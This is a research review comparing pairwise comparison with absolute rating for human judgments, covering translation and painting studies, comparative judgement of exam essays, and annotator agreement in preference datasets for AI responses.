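The same three translators judged each translation in all three formats. To measure agreement, the researchers converted the error scores into wins, losses and ties between translations. They also paired translation systems of similar quality so that easy decisions did not dominate the results.

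The translators marked single translations in 2023 for another project and did the side-by-side tasks in 2024. By then they had already worked on the same translations and had another year's experience, either of which could have made them more consistent on the side-by-side tasks.

The table shows chance-corrected agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, for all texts and for the shortest and longest thirds.

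| Texts | One at a time | Side-by-side marking | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, all | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Shortest third | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Longest third | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| English to German, all | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shortest third | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Longest third | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Simply choosing the better translation raised agreement by 0.02 for Chinese and less than 0.01 for German. Marking errors side by side produced the only large overall gain, for German. Song and colleagues describe agreement as higher in both side-by-side formats, but say the increase is not significant among experts.

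For short texts, choosing had a clear advantage. For the longest German texts, which averaged 129 words, translators agreed more when they had marked the translations one at a time. Marking them separately also produced more agreement when the two German translations were worded very similarly (0.28 against 0.22). Song and colleagues suggest that choosing between long passages is mentally demanding because the translator has to weigh accuracy and style in both at once. But the effect of length is uncertain, because each third of the German data contained only about 35 texts and choosing did much better on those of middle length (0.23 against 0.10).

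The experiment also shows how having both items in view might reduce noise. Two translations often contain the same mistake, and a translator who marks it in one but overlooks it in the other creates a false difference between them. Translators who worked on one translation at a time marked shared mistakes consistently 27% of the time for Chinese and 45% for German, compared with 68% and 79% when they saw the two side by side. In Thurstone's terms, the errors in their impressions of the two translations became more strongly correlated, so more of them cancelled out.

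However, consistency also rose for translations that the translators never saw together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Song and colleagues think comparing translations side by side made the translators more alert to errors in general. Familiarity with the texts would also raise consistency, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Having so few ties may also have lowered agreement when translators marked one translation at a time. A minor punctuation error lowers a translation's score by 0.1 points, so one comma can decide which of two otherwise equal translations wins. Only about 7% of pairs tied under this method, compared with 16% to 19% when translators simply chose the better translation. They might have agreed more often if they had been able to call near-equal scores a tie.

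Choosing between translations also helped rank the systems. It showed a significant difference in eight of the ten pairs of systems, compared with six for marking errors in one translation at a time, and Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less. However, it missed a difference between two German systems that both kinds of error marking detected.

### Experts judging paintings

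The most thorough of these experiments is the study of Chinese paintings by Zhao and colleagues. Fifteen specialists from art academies took part, five for each of three categories of painting. They judged brush technique, colour, composition, mood and overall quality. To make rating easier, the researchers provided reference paintings that showed what each score from 1 to 5 meant. Two days after finishing the ratings, the specialists compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category, with ties allowed.

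Averaged over the 15 combinations of category and quality, Kendall's W was 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for rankings based on ratings. Comparisons gave the higher value in 14 of the 15. The gains were largest for overall quality and mood and smallest for colour. As in Belz and Kow's study, comparing helped most with the criteria that were hardest to define.

However, each expert made 612 choices but gave only 50 scores, and more judgments produce a steadier ranking even if each judgment is no better. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared single judgments. They worked out which painting each expert's scores favoured in each of the 612 pairs, and compared agreement on these implied choices with agreement on the direct ones.

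| Agreement on the same 612 pairs | Direct choices | Choices implied by scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa for five experts | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| All five experts agree | 42% | 29% |
| At least four agree | 66% | 53% |

Comparisons were still ahead in 12 of the 15 combinations, down from 14. If anything, this control favors the ratings, because each implied choice uses two scores. The result is good evidence that the experts' individual choices were more consistent, and that the number of judgments does not explain the whole gap.

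Ties may explain some of the remaining gap. On a five-point scale, many of the 50 paintings must receive the same score, and the control treats a tie as a separate answer. Two experts with nearly the same ranking will seem to disagree if one gives two paintings a 4 and the other gives them a 4 and a 5. The average similarity between two experts' rankings was 0.74 for comparing and 0.62 for rating by Spearman's correlation, but 0.55 and 0.53 by Kendall's tau. Ties affect the two measures differently, so a finer rating scale might have narrowed the gap.

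The order of the tasks also favoured comparing. Every expert rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they began to compare them. Zhao and colleagues chose this order to stop the comparisons from influencing the scores, and they acknowledge that familiarity may have had some effect. If half of the experts had started with the comparisons, as in the gesture study, the researchers could have measured that effect.

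Time was far from equal. The experts spent about 7 hours rating and 108 hours comparing, so the project could have afforded many more ratings. A standard formula shows what they would have achieved. If the average correlation between two people's rankings is r, the reliability of an average over m people is

m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Based on the Spearman figures, five experts who compare reach a reliability of 0.93. Nine experts would match that by rating, in about 13 hours total, if the extra experts agreed with one another as well as the first five did. Comparing produced a better ranking from each expert, but if more experts had been available, rating would have reached the same reliability in much less time in total.

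*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) tested a relative of pairwise comparison in which annotators see a small set of items, usually four, and pick the highest and the lowest. The annotators judged how positive or negative words and phrases were. With equal numbers of annotations, best-worst scaling gave significantly more reliable results than a rating scale. The advantage was clearest with about five annotations per item or fewer, and the method also did better on complex phrases, such as those with negations. However, each best-worst annotation takes more work than a rating, because the annotator has to read four items instead of one. Each annotation also gives the order of five of the six possible pairs among those four items.

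### Why easy pairs inflate agreement

Agreement on choices depends heavily on which pairs people see. Under Thurstone's Case V, two annotators with equally noisy impressions agree on 50% of pairs if the items are equal in quality, 64% if the gap is one dispersion unit, 85% if it is two and 97% if it is three. A researcher can therefore raise agreement from poor to nearly perfect just by choosing easier pairs.

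*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* describes a study in which eight people judged how well captions described images. They rated ten captioned images from 1 to 5, compared ten pairs of captioned images, and compared ten pairs of captions for the same image. The images and captions came from a dataset that already had average ratings, so the difficulty of each pair is known.

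| Judgments | Average gap in existing ratings | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different images | 2.57 | 95% | 0.85 |
| Pairs with the same image | 1.16 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Choices implied by ratings | 1.39 | 85% | 0.69 |

Comparing raises agreement by only five percentage points when the same-image pairs are measured against the pairs in the last row, which are about as hard. The difference between the first and last rows is ten points, but the pairs with different images were much easier. The gap of 1.39 in the last row is calculated from the published ratings of the ten captioned images and covers all 45 pairs they can form.

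Even that may be too high. Eight of the 45 pairs were closer in quality than any same-image pair. The researchers left out a pair when a rater had given both items the same score, which removed some of the hard cases but probably not all. The sample is also so small that one person's answers to two questions caused all the disagreement about pairs with different images. A rating took about 10 seconds and a comparison about 9.5.

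Agreement figures from different studies can't show which annotators were more careful, because agreement also depends on how much the items differ in quality. Song and colleagues deliberately chose translation systems of similar quality. Zhao and colleagues chose good, medium and poor paintings, so their experts saw many pairs with an obvious winner. Higher agreement about the paintings therefore doesn't mean that art specialists are more consistent than translators. A fair test of the two formats has to use the same pairs for both, as in the control with 612 pairs of paintings.

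### How large is the advantage?

The formula for averaging people's judgments puts several of these experiments on a common scale, which is the number of people who would have to rate the items to match the reliability of one person comparing them. A value of 2 means that one person comparing is as reliable as two people rating, and a value below 1 means that rating is more reliable.

| Task | Comparing | Rating | Raters needed per person comparing | Judgments per person, comparing and rating |
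|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia references, clarity | 0.69 | 0.49 | 2.2 | 30 and 30 |
| Gestures | 0.22 | 0.12 | 2.1 | 10 and 20 |
| Descriptions, clarity | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.9 | 112 and 112 |
| Weather forecasts, clarity | 0.61 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 55 and 22 |
| Paintings, rankings | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.7 | 612 and 50 |
| Paintings, single pairs | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1.3 | one choice and two scores per pair |
| Translation from Chinese | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1.1 | one choice and two scores per pair |
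| Descriptions, fluency | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 112 and 112 |
| Weather forecasts, readability | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 55 and 22 |
| Translation into German | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.0 | one choice and two scores per pair |
| Wikipedia references, fluency | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.8 | 30 and 30 |

The second and third columns show agreement between two people. The figures for the translations and the single pairs of paintings are chance-corrected agreement instead of correlations, so those three rows are rougher than the others. The translation rows use the choice-only format.

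The values range from 0.8 to 2.2. Most of the high values are for criteria that people may find hard to define, such as clarity or the overall quality of a painting. The values for fluency and translation quality are close to 1. Shah and colleagues' results for distances and circles suggest a much larger advantage on some factual questions, where people have to express an impression in an unfamiliar unit. Their results for slogans suggest a small advantage.

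A twofold advantage per person is useful when annotators are scarce or slow to train. When they are plentiful, the better format is the one that takes less time to reach the same reliability, and which format is faster also varies by task. Comparing was faster than rating on all seven crowd tasks, but it took far longer for the paintings because the experts compared so many pairs.

AI responses share features with the cases at both ends of the table. "Helpful" is at least as vague a criterion as "clear", which should favour comparing. But many responses are longer than the translated texts, and for the German translations, comparing had lost its advantage once the texts reached about 130 words.

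## Does the gain come from comparing, or from more judgments and better statistics?

Researchers usually collect many pairwise comparisons of each item and combine them with a statistical model, but they often collect only one rating per item and use it as it stands. The advantage of comparing might therefore come from the extra judgments or the model rather than from seeing two items together. Researchers at English exam boards have tested this possibility with pupils' essays.

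### How exam boards use comparisons

In England, one examiner normally marks each exam essay, using a mark scheme that describes the work expected at each level. Under comparative judgement, examiners instead choose the better of two essays, over many pairs. A statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry, turns their choices into a score for each essay. AQA's *Comparative Judgement*, an exam board's guide to the method, says the method's biggest advantage is that many examiners judge each pupil's work, so one rogue judgment cannot determine the result.

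Exam boards have also tried using comparisons to link tests, which *Research Matters 33* (2022) distinguishes from using them to replace marks. Examiners mark the scripts as usual, and the comparisons help the board decide where to put this year's grade boundaries (Williamson, 2022, *How are standard-maintaining activities based on Comparative Judgement affected by mismarking*). For this, the board needs to know only how two exams differ in difficulty. Replacing marks demands more, because each pupil's grade then depends on the score of their own essay.

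Advocates of replacing marking with comparative judgement point to its reliability. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* cites an overview of 16 exercises with reliabilities between 0.73 and 0.99, higher than essay marking usually achieves. Holmes, Black and Morin's study for the exam regulator Ofqual, *Rank ordering versus marking*, found that two examiners' marks for the same history answers had an average correlation of about 0.53.

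But the higher figures describe scores built from many judgments, while 0.53 describes agreement between two individual examiners. If ten such examiners marked every history answer, the averaging formula in the previous section gives their average mark a reliability of about 0.92.

### Comparisons built from marks

Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tried to separate the effect of comparing essays from that of pooling many judgments. They used 150 essays of about 500 words from a GCSE English exam, which pupils in England take at 16. In earlier studies, 17 examiners had each marked all 150 essays out of 40, and another 16 had compared them in random pairs, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons.

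Benton and Gallacher then built a set of artificial comparisons from the marks:

1. They took a real comparison, such as judge 10 comparing essay 108 with essay 20.
2. They looked up the marks that marker 10, a different person, had given those two essays.
3. They counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, or picked one at random if the marks were equal.
4. They did the same for every other real comparison and fitted the same kind of statistical model to the results.

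The artificial comparisons therefore matched the real ones in number, pairing and statistical treatment, but were made without asking any marker which of two essays was better.

The researchers judged the scores by how well they predicted the same pupils' results in English Language coursework done under supervision at school and in the whole English Literature qualification. The table gives the rank correlations.

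| Scores from | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Language coursework | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Real comparisons, adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25.2 | 0.512 | 0.578 |
| Artificial comparisons | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| One marker, raw | 1 | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One marker, rescaled | 1 | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Two markers, raw | 2 | 14 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
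| Two markers, rescaled | 2 | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| All 17 markers, average | 17 | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |
| Principal examiner | 1 | unknown | 0.608 | 0.692 |

Real comparisons predicted pupils' other results better than one examiner's raw mark did. Artificial comparisons did about as well as real ones, slightly worse for Language and slightly better for Literature. Benton and Gallacher concluded that the benefit comes from the number of judgments and how researchers combine them, and that placing two essays side by side does not improve the judgments themselves.

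Rescaling accounts for part of that benefit. The researchers subtracted each examiner's average mark from her marks and divided by their standard deviation, which removes differences in leniency and in how widely examiners spread their marks. This closed between a third and a half of the gap between one raw mark and the random comparisons. For Language, it also closed the whole gap between one raw mark and the adaptive comparisons. Rescaling worked because every examiner had marked 150 essays, whereas the NeurIPS reviewers had scored too few papers for it to help.

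Examiners judged essays about four times as fast when they compared them as when they marked them. A comparison took 3.5 minutes and covered two essays, while marking one essay took about 7 minutes, a rough estimate from the markers' questionnaire answers. But each essay was compared 13 times, which took 23.5 minutes per essay. Two rescaled marks took about 14 minutes and predicted pupils' results at least as well.

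The two methods seem to have rewarded the same qualities. Scores from random comparisons correlated at 0.80 with the average of the 17 marks, close to the maximum of 0.85 that their imperfect reliability would allow. Examiners who compared essays favoured long ones no more than the principal examiner did.

The test was not perfectly even. The examiners who compared had experience of marking this paper and the 17 markers did not, which should have helped the real comparisons. The random treatment of tied marks should have helped them too. But each artificial comparison was based on two careful marks, which took about 14 minutes together, while a real comparison took 3.5 minutes.

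The test is also too small to detect a modest advantage. With about 125 pupils, chance could easily shift the difference between two such correlations by 0.1. If one person comparing were as reliable as 1.3 people rating, as for single pairs of Chinese paintings in Zhao and colleagues' study, then with 13 judgments per essay the real comparisons would have correlations only about 0.02 higher than the artificial ones. If the figure were two people rating, the difference would be about 0.07, and the result does count against an advantage that large.

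### Why reliability figures can mislead

Benton and Gallacher measured how well the scores predicted two outcomes, instead of how reliable the scores were, because they did not trust the reliability figures. On the same 150 essays, adaptive pairing had a reported reliability of 0.97 and random pairing 0.72, yet the adaptive scores predicted both outcomes less well.

The figures are values of scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between essays:

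reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

Adaptive pairing uses the results so far to match essays that seem close in quality. This avoids lopsided pairs, which reveal little, but it can also exaggerate the differences between essays. Suppose eight essays are equally good and the judges decide by tossing a coin. The four that win their first comparison then meet one another, and two of them win again. Neither of those two has met a first-round loser, which would have had an even chance of beating it and lowering its score. The model adds up the gaps along these chains of lucky wins, so the scores spread out, and the formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

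A reliability of 0.72 means error makes up 28% of the variance. If adaptive pairing tripled every distance between essays and left the estimated errors unchanged, error would make up 3% of the variance and the reliability would rise to 0.97, although the order of the essays would stay the same.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliabilities above 0.8 from purely random data. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) measured this inflation in real judgments of the GCSE essays by collecting comparisons of every possible pair in a subset, which leaves no room for adaptive selection. In this preliminary analysis, reliability fell from 0.97 to 0.82.

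*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that these findings led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive, and led No More Marking, which runs the largest comparative judgement platform, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme. The highest reliabilities in the older literature therefore need checking for how the researchers chose the pairs. Holmes and colleagues mention one adaptive study of geography essays in which reliability was very high but the scores correlated at only 0.63 with ordinary marks.

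Random pairing avoids this inflation, but its reliability figures are still hard to compare with those for marking, because the two methods put essays on different scales. A more direct check is to divide the judges into two groups, score the essays separately from each group's choices and correlate the two sets of scores. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, list this split-halves method and scale separation reliability as the two widely used reliability estimates.

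### Quick marking by several examiners

If pooling produces the gain, several quick marks should work as well as many comparisons. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested this with 15 experienced GCSE English examiners and three ways of judging essays:

- **Pairwise comparison.** The examiner chooses the better of two essays, with no ties. Each essay appeared in about 19 random pairs.
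- **Rank ordering.** She sorts a pack of ten essays from best to worst. Each essay appeared in seven or eight packs.
- **Levels-only marking.** She picks a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, using short descriptions of each level. Five examiners marked each essay.

In levels-only marking, examiners assign each essay a level without choosing an exact mark within it, which ordinary marking requires. Levels-only marking took 3.1 minutes per essay, compared with 8.9 for ordinary marking. A pairwise comparison took 3.7 minutes and a pack of ten took 30.6.

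Walland and Benton used a different set of 150 essays for each method, so that no examiner could speed up by remembering an essay. They measured predictive value as the correlation with the pupil's mark on a similar essay in another exam. They also left out some of the judgments at random to work out how the results would have changed with fewer.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Reliability | Predictive value |
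|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels-only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Pairwise | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Rank ordering | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise | 8 | 243 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Levels-only | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Pairwise | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Rank ordering | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
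| Pairwise | 18.7 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

(The reliability of ordinary marking is a range from earlier research, and the three predictive values behind its other range come from the three sets of essays.)

Three levels-only marks per essay gave a predictive value of 0.71 in about the time ordinary marking takes. Pairwise comparison needed ten judgments per essay, and nearly twice as many hours, to reach the same value. A single levels-only mark predicted as well as four comparisons, which took more than twice as long per essay even though examiners read faster when comparing, at 1.8 minutes per essay.

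Pairwise comparison was especially weak with few judgments. Its reliability was only 0.38 with four comparisons per essay but rose to 0.75 with ten, while the averaging formula would predict about 0.61 from the four-comparison result. Early comparisons do little to establish an essay's position because the quality of the essays it is compared with is still uncertain.

The differences in predictive value between the three new methods were not statistically significant, partly because each method had its own essays. The essays used for rank ordering may have put it at a disadvantage, since ordinary marks also predicted least well for that set. The reliabilities come from different formulas and are only roughly comparable. The hours leave out training and monitoring, and comparisons may need less of both. The study does clearly show that pooling helps, whichever kind of judgment examiners make.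 Scores from at least three levels-only marks per essay, or from all 18.7 comparisons, predicted significantly better than a single ordinary mark.

Holmes and colleagues were more favourable about the time comparisons need. Their examiners compared each answer to three history questions more than 20 times, which took much longer than marking. But the researchers estimated that far fewer comparisons would predict pupils' results equally well, in about the same time as marking. Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload* quotes Ofqual's further conclusion that paired comparison can match double marking "with significantly less time invested". Benton and Gallacher found the reverse for English. Which method is faster probably depends on the subject and on how long its mark scheme takes to apply.

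The history study also tested comparison without pooling. Each examiner ranked 60 answers, using six or seven sample answers as fixed points. On average, their rankings correlated 0.59 with the principal examiner's, compared with 0.57 for examiners who marked, and the difference was not significant. But most of the examiners who ranked had never marked the paper, so they might have done better with equal experience.

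### Single decisions and simple scores

Pooling can hide differences in the quality of individual judgments, so *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks* (Gill, 2022) looked at decisions one pair at a time. Gill used 20 datasets from trials in which examiners had compared scripts in English, geography, sociology and maths. For each pair, Gill picked a winner in two ways, by the examiner's choice and by the higher original mark, and checked which better matched the pupils' results on other papers in the same subject.

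Decisions based on marks did better than direct choices in 16 of the 20 datasets. In one large English study, for example, the correlation with pupils' other results was 0.66 for decisions based on marks and 0.57 for direct choices. Several datasets come from the same study, so the 20 are not independent, but marks also did better in eight of the ten studies. This was despite different examiners usually having marked the two scripts in a pair, with no correction for differences in leniency.

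Part of the explanation may be that the other results were also marks. If mark schemes reward habits such as covering every required point, marks on one paper will predict marks on another partly for that reason. Gill acknowledges that examiners making comparisons may have rewarded different skills. For English essays, however, Walland and Benton report that comparisons of the first essay predicted scores on the second no better when those scores came from comparison than when they came from marking.

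Many scripts also contain answers to several questions. An examiner who marks such a script judges each answer and adds up the marks, so the original mark already pools several judgments, and some of her errors cancel out. An examiner who compares two whole scripts makes one overall decision.

Benton and Gallacher had added statistics to marks. Ian Jones, a mathematics education researcher, instead removed the statistical model from comparisons in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* (2025). He reanalysed published studies using raw scores in place of the model's estimates, and the results were less reliable and less valid in only about a fifth of cases.

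For comparisons, the number of judgments usually matters more than the statistical model. This makes sense when pairs are random, because essays of similar quality will be compared with similar sets of essays, and win counts will order them much as the model would. Marks gain more from a model because it can correct for differences in markers' leniency.

### Are expert comparisons valid in themselves?

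Some advocates of comparative judgement argue that it needs no separate evidence of validity. They say that a mark scheme captures only part of what makes work good, while experts can recognise good work when they see it, so the experts' combined choices are the best available definition of quality. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* calls this the "intrinsic validity" argument and objects that researchers rarely say who counts as an expert.

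Alastair Pollitt proposed inviting parents, politicians and journalists to judge, and perhaps discarding the judgments of "misfits", people whose choices differ too much from everyone else's. Researchers have often removed misfitting examiners too. But if the experts' collective opinion defines quality, it is hard to justify excluding an expert because she disagrees with the others.

The choice of judges can change what the scores measure. In one study of pupils' understanding of a chemistry experiment, pupil judges prioritized factual recall, while teachers prioritized scientific explanation. Both groups' scores were reliable (0.89 for pupils and 0.87 for teachers), so reliability could not show which group was measuring the right thing.

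Comparative judgement also raises a problem of fairness when the stakes are high. A pupil who loses a university place can check her marks against a mark scheme and appeal. Under comparative judgement, the board can show her which comparisons her essay lost, or send the essay for more comparisons, as Pollitt suggested. But neither step shows that the judges used acceptable criteria. In *Judges views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering*, the examiners from Walland and Benton's study said they and others would need reassurance that such methods are fair.

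Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, replied that they largely agree. They wrote that intrinsic validity would be a weak basis for reforming exams, and that they were surprised to be cited as believing in it, because they had run studies to test whether comparisons are valid. Several of those studies tested whether scores for open-ended maths work reflected mathematics or good writing. Numeracy results predicted the scores among secondary pupils, but writing results did not. Among primary pupils both did, so writing skill had probably influenced the judges.

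Expertise mattered too. When people who had not studied maths since age 16 compared undergraduate work, their judgments were unreliable and agreed only modestly with mathematicians' judgments. In another study, expert judges said that "originality and flair" had counted in a pupil's favour and that errors and untidy presentation had counted against the pupil. Untidiness is a doubtful criterion for mathematical ability, and the judges' choices alone would not have shown that it influenced them.

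In *Validity objections to comparative judgement* (2024), Jones conceded that the objection about misfitting judges has merit, and said he would normally exclude only those who had judged carelessly or in bad faith. He also acknowledged that advocates, including himself, have written the vast majority of the literature. Most of the less favourable experiments described here come from Cambridge, which runs conventional exams. The two sides now agree that each use of the method needs its own evidence of validity, but they still disagree about whether researchers have shown that people are better at comparing.

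### Why did examiners gain so little from comparing?

Jones cites a classroom experiment as evidence that people are better at comparing. In *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement* (Jones and Wheadon, 2015), 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 judged 24 answers to a question about fractions. About half compared answers in pairs, and the rest rated one answer at a time with a slider from 0 ("could not be worse") to 100 ("could not be better"). The pupils had no training and no criteria beyond the phrase "understanding of fractions".

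The researchers scored the answers separately for each of three schools. The average correlation between the schools' scores was 0.86 for comparing and −0.02 for rating. The correlations with experts' scores were 0.85 for comparing and 0.07 for rating.

Pooling cannot explain this gap, because each answer received about 25 ratings in each school. If individual pupils' ratings had a correlation of even 0.1 with each other, the average of 25 would have a reliability of about 0.7. The pupils' ratings must therefore have contained almost no shared information, which suggests that many pupils did not know how to use the slider or did not take it seriously. However, an expert's ratings of the same answers had a correlation of 0.70 with the scores from expert comparisons.

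Unlike these pupils and the crowd workers in Shah and colleagues' experiments, exam markers have both experience and a detailed mark scheme. The scheme gives every marker the same fixed description to judge against. Gill suggests that marking is in this sense also a relative judgment, of the script against the scheme. He contrasts his results with those of an earlier experiment he and Tom Bramley published in 2013, in which examiners judged scripts without a mark scheme and were better at relative judgments than absolute ones.

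The other expert studies fit this explanation only partly. Song and colleagues' translators, who followed a detailed scheme for marking errors, gained almost nothing overall from simply choosing the better translation. But Zhao and colleagues' art specialists had reference paintings for each score, and they were still less consistent when scoring paintings than when comparing them. Reference paintings may help less than a detailed scheme because raters see an example of each score but aren't told what to look for in other paintings.

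Marks also benefit from a finer scale, which produces fewer ties. If an examiner's marks out of 40 have a standard deviation of 6, only about 5% of random pairs will tie. On a five-point scale with every score used equally often, 20% will. Marks are therefore less likely than coarse ratings to look noisy because of ties.

Examiners also spend longer on each mark than crowd workers spend on each score, and they judge long texts, for which seeing two side by side should help less. None of these experiments varied the mark scheme, the scale and the time separately, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

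Annotators who rate AI responses usually have less guidance than exam markers. The instructions in Bansal and colleagues' study, for example, do not describe what a 5 looks like. Annotators' ratings may therefore be closer to the crowd workers' ratings than to examiners' marks. Describing each score more clearly, using several annotators per response and correcting for leniency could all make the ratings more consistent without any comparisons.

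## How stable are people's choices between AI responses?

Two people who separately choose the better of two AI responses usually agree on 60% to 80% of pairs. Researchers have rarely checked whether one person makes the same choice twice. In the clearest test so far, people repeated their earlier choice about two thirds of the time. These figures depend on who is judging, how different the responses are and whether judges can choose a tie.

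### The early figures

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked paid workers to compare two summaries of the same text. Two workers agreed 73% of the time, excluding pairs that someone found too close to call. Two of the researchers agreed equally often, so carelessness among the paid workers probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where one model wrote both summaries, and about 80% of the easiest pairs, where a person wrote one summary and a baseline model wrote the other. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed pairs with each other.

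In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected preferences between responses to general instructions. Workers who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Workers in a second group, who took no test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so screening was not necessary for this level of agreement.

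Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found less agreement. Crowdworkers talked to an AI system and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, with no option to call them equal. Their choices matched those of researchers at Anthropic, the system's developer, about 63% of the time. The team assessed workers mainly by how sophisticated their conversations were, and did not filter them by agreement.

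### What 63% agreement means

Two annotators may agree on only about 63% of pairs even if each picks the better response three times in four. If one response in each pair is better, and each annotator picks it 76% of the time and makes mistakes independently, both are right on 0.76 × 0.76 = 57.8% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.24 × 0.24 = 5.8%, so they agree on about 63.5%.

The same calculation can be run backwards:

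share choosing the better response = ½ + ½ × √(2 × agreement − 1)

Agreement of 59% corresponds to picking the better response 71% of the time, 73% corresponds to 84%, and 80% corresponds to 89%.

These are upper limits on average accuracy, because pairs vary in difficulty. If half the pairs are obvious and the rest are so close that annotators pick the better response only 52% of the time, average accuracy is 76% and annotators agree 75% of the time. Shared biases, such as a preference for long answers, raise agreement further.

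Many labels are wrong even when agreement is fairly high. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work that estimates noise above 20% in many preference datasets. Collecting several labels per pair reduces this noise. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the majority choice of three workers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% expected if workers made mistakes independently. But *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) points out that Stiennon's team collected only about one label per summary so that it could cover more summaries.

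### Agreement in later datasets

More recent studies cover a wider range of annotators and material. *Safe RLHF* (2023) and *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, asked about helpfulness and harm separately. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained staff with members of the public. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) collected new choices for 1,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' data. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) tested pictures composed by text-only language models, and *DramaGrow* (2026) tested AI-written drama series.

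| Study | Annotators | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers | One overall preference | 62% |
| | | Helpfulness and safety separately | 69% and 67% |
| *RMB* | Students | Helpfulness and harmlessness separately, with a list of points to consider | 70% and 86% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | A trained group and a lay group | 209 pairs of responses from one model, ties allowed | 70% |
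| De Langis and colleagues | Three online workers per pair | 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies, no ties | 59% |
| *Autoregressive Mosaics* | Two people | 350 pairs, mostly chosen to range from close to clearly different | 71% |
| *DramaGrow* | Five people, two with professional drama experience | 96 pairs, with a "hard to distinguish" option | 76% to 78% |

(The *DramaGrow* range is calculated from its counts. All five people agreed on 54 pairs, four agreed on 20 and three agreed on 21.)

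When ties are allowed, two groups can disagree without choosing opposite winners. The two groups in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* gave different answers on 30% of pairs but chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. In the other disagreements, one group chose a winner and the other chose a tie. When annotators have to pick a winner, every disagreement is a choice of opposite winners, so 70% agreement without ties indicates much more conflict than 70% agreement with them.

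Agreement can be much higher between a few people with similar training. In Liang and colleagues' study, two researchers compared 400 pairs of conversations about films with the same chatbot and agreed with a kappa of 0.83. They were told to pick the conversation after which a user would be more likely to return, or to answer "cannot tell". But their choices conflicted with about a third of the users' own ratings, so the researchers may have applied a standard that the users did not share.

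Some published agreement figures come from data that researchers have already filtered for agreement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators judge most pairs on a six-step scale with no tie option. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw answers. The researchers then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average answer was near zero raised it to 0.878.

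The higher figures are a poor measure of how consistent the annotators were. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always give the same answer, so keeping the three most similar answers would produce perfect agreement. The filtering may still make the data more useful for training, but 0.489 is the better measure of how well people agreed.

### Does the same person make the same choice again?

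In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* described earlier, participants chose the same side in 68% of repeated pairs. The conditions should have favoured consistency. The responses answered questions that the participants had asked ChatGPT, and a language model had selected pairs with substantial differences. Participants might also have remembered some of their choices. However, they could answer "about the same", so some may have switched to a tie rather than to the other response.

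Participants repeated 74% of their choices when they had called one response "much better" (34 of 46) and 59% when they had called it "slightly better" (17 of 29). With so few repeated comparisons, this difference could be due to chance, and the true overall rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%. The researchers excluded slight preferences when they built their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 judgments that favoured one response.

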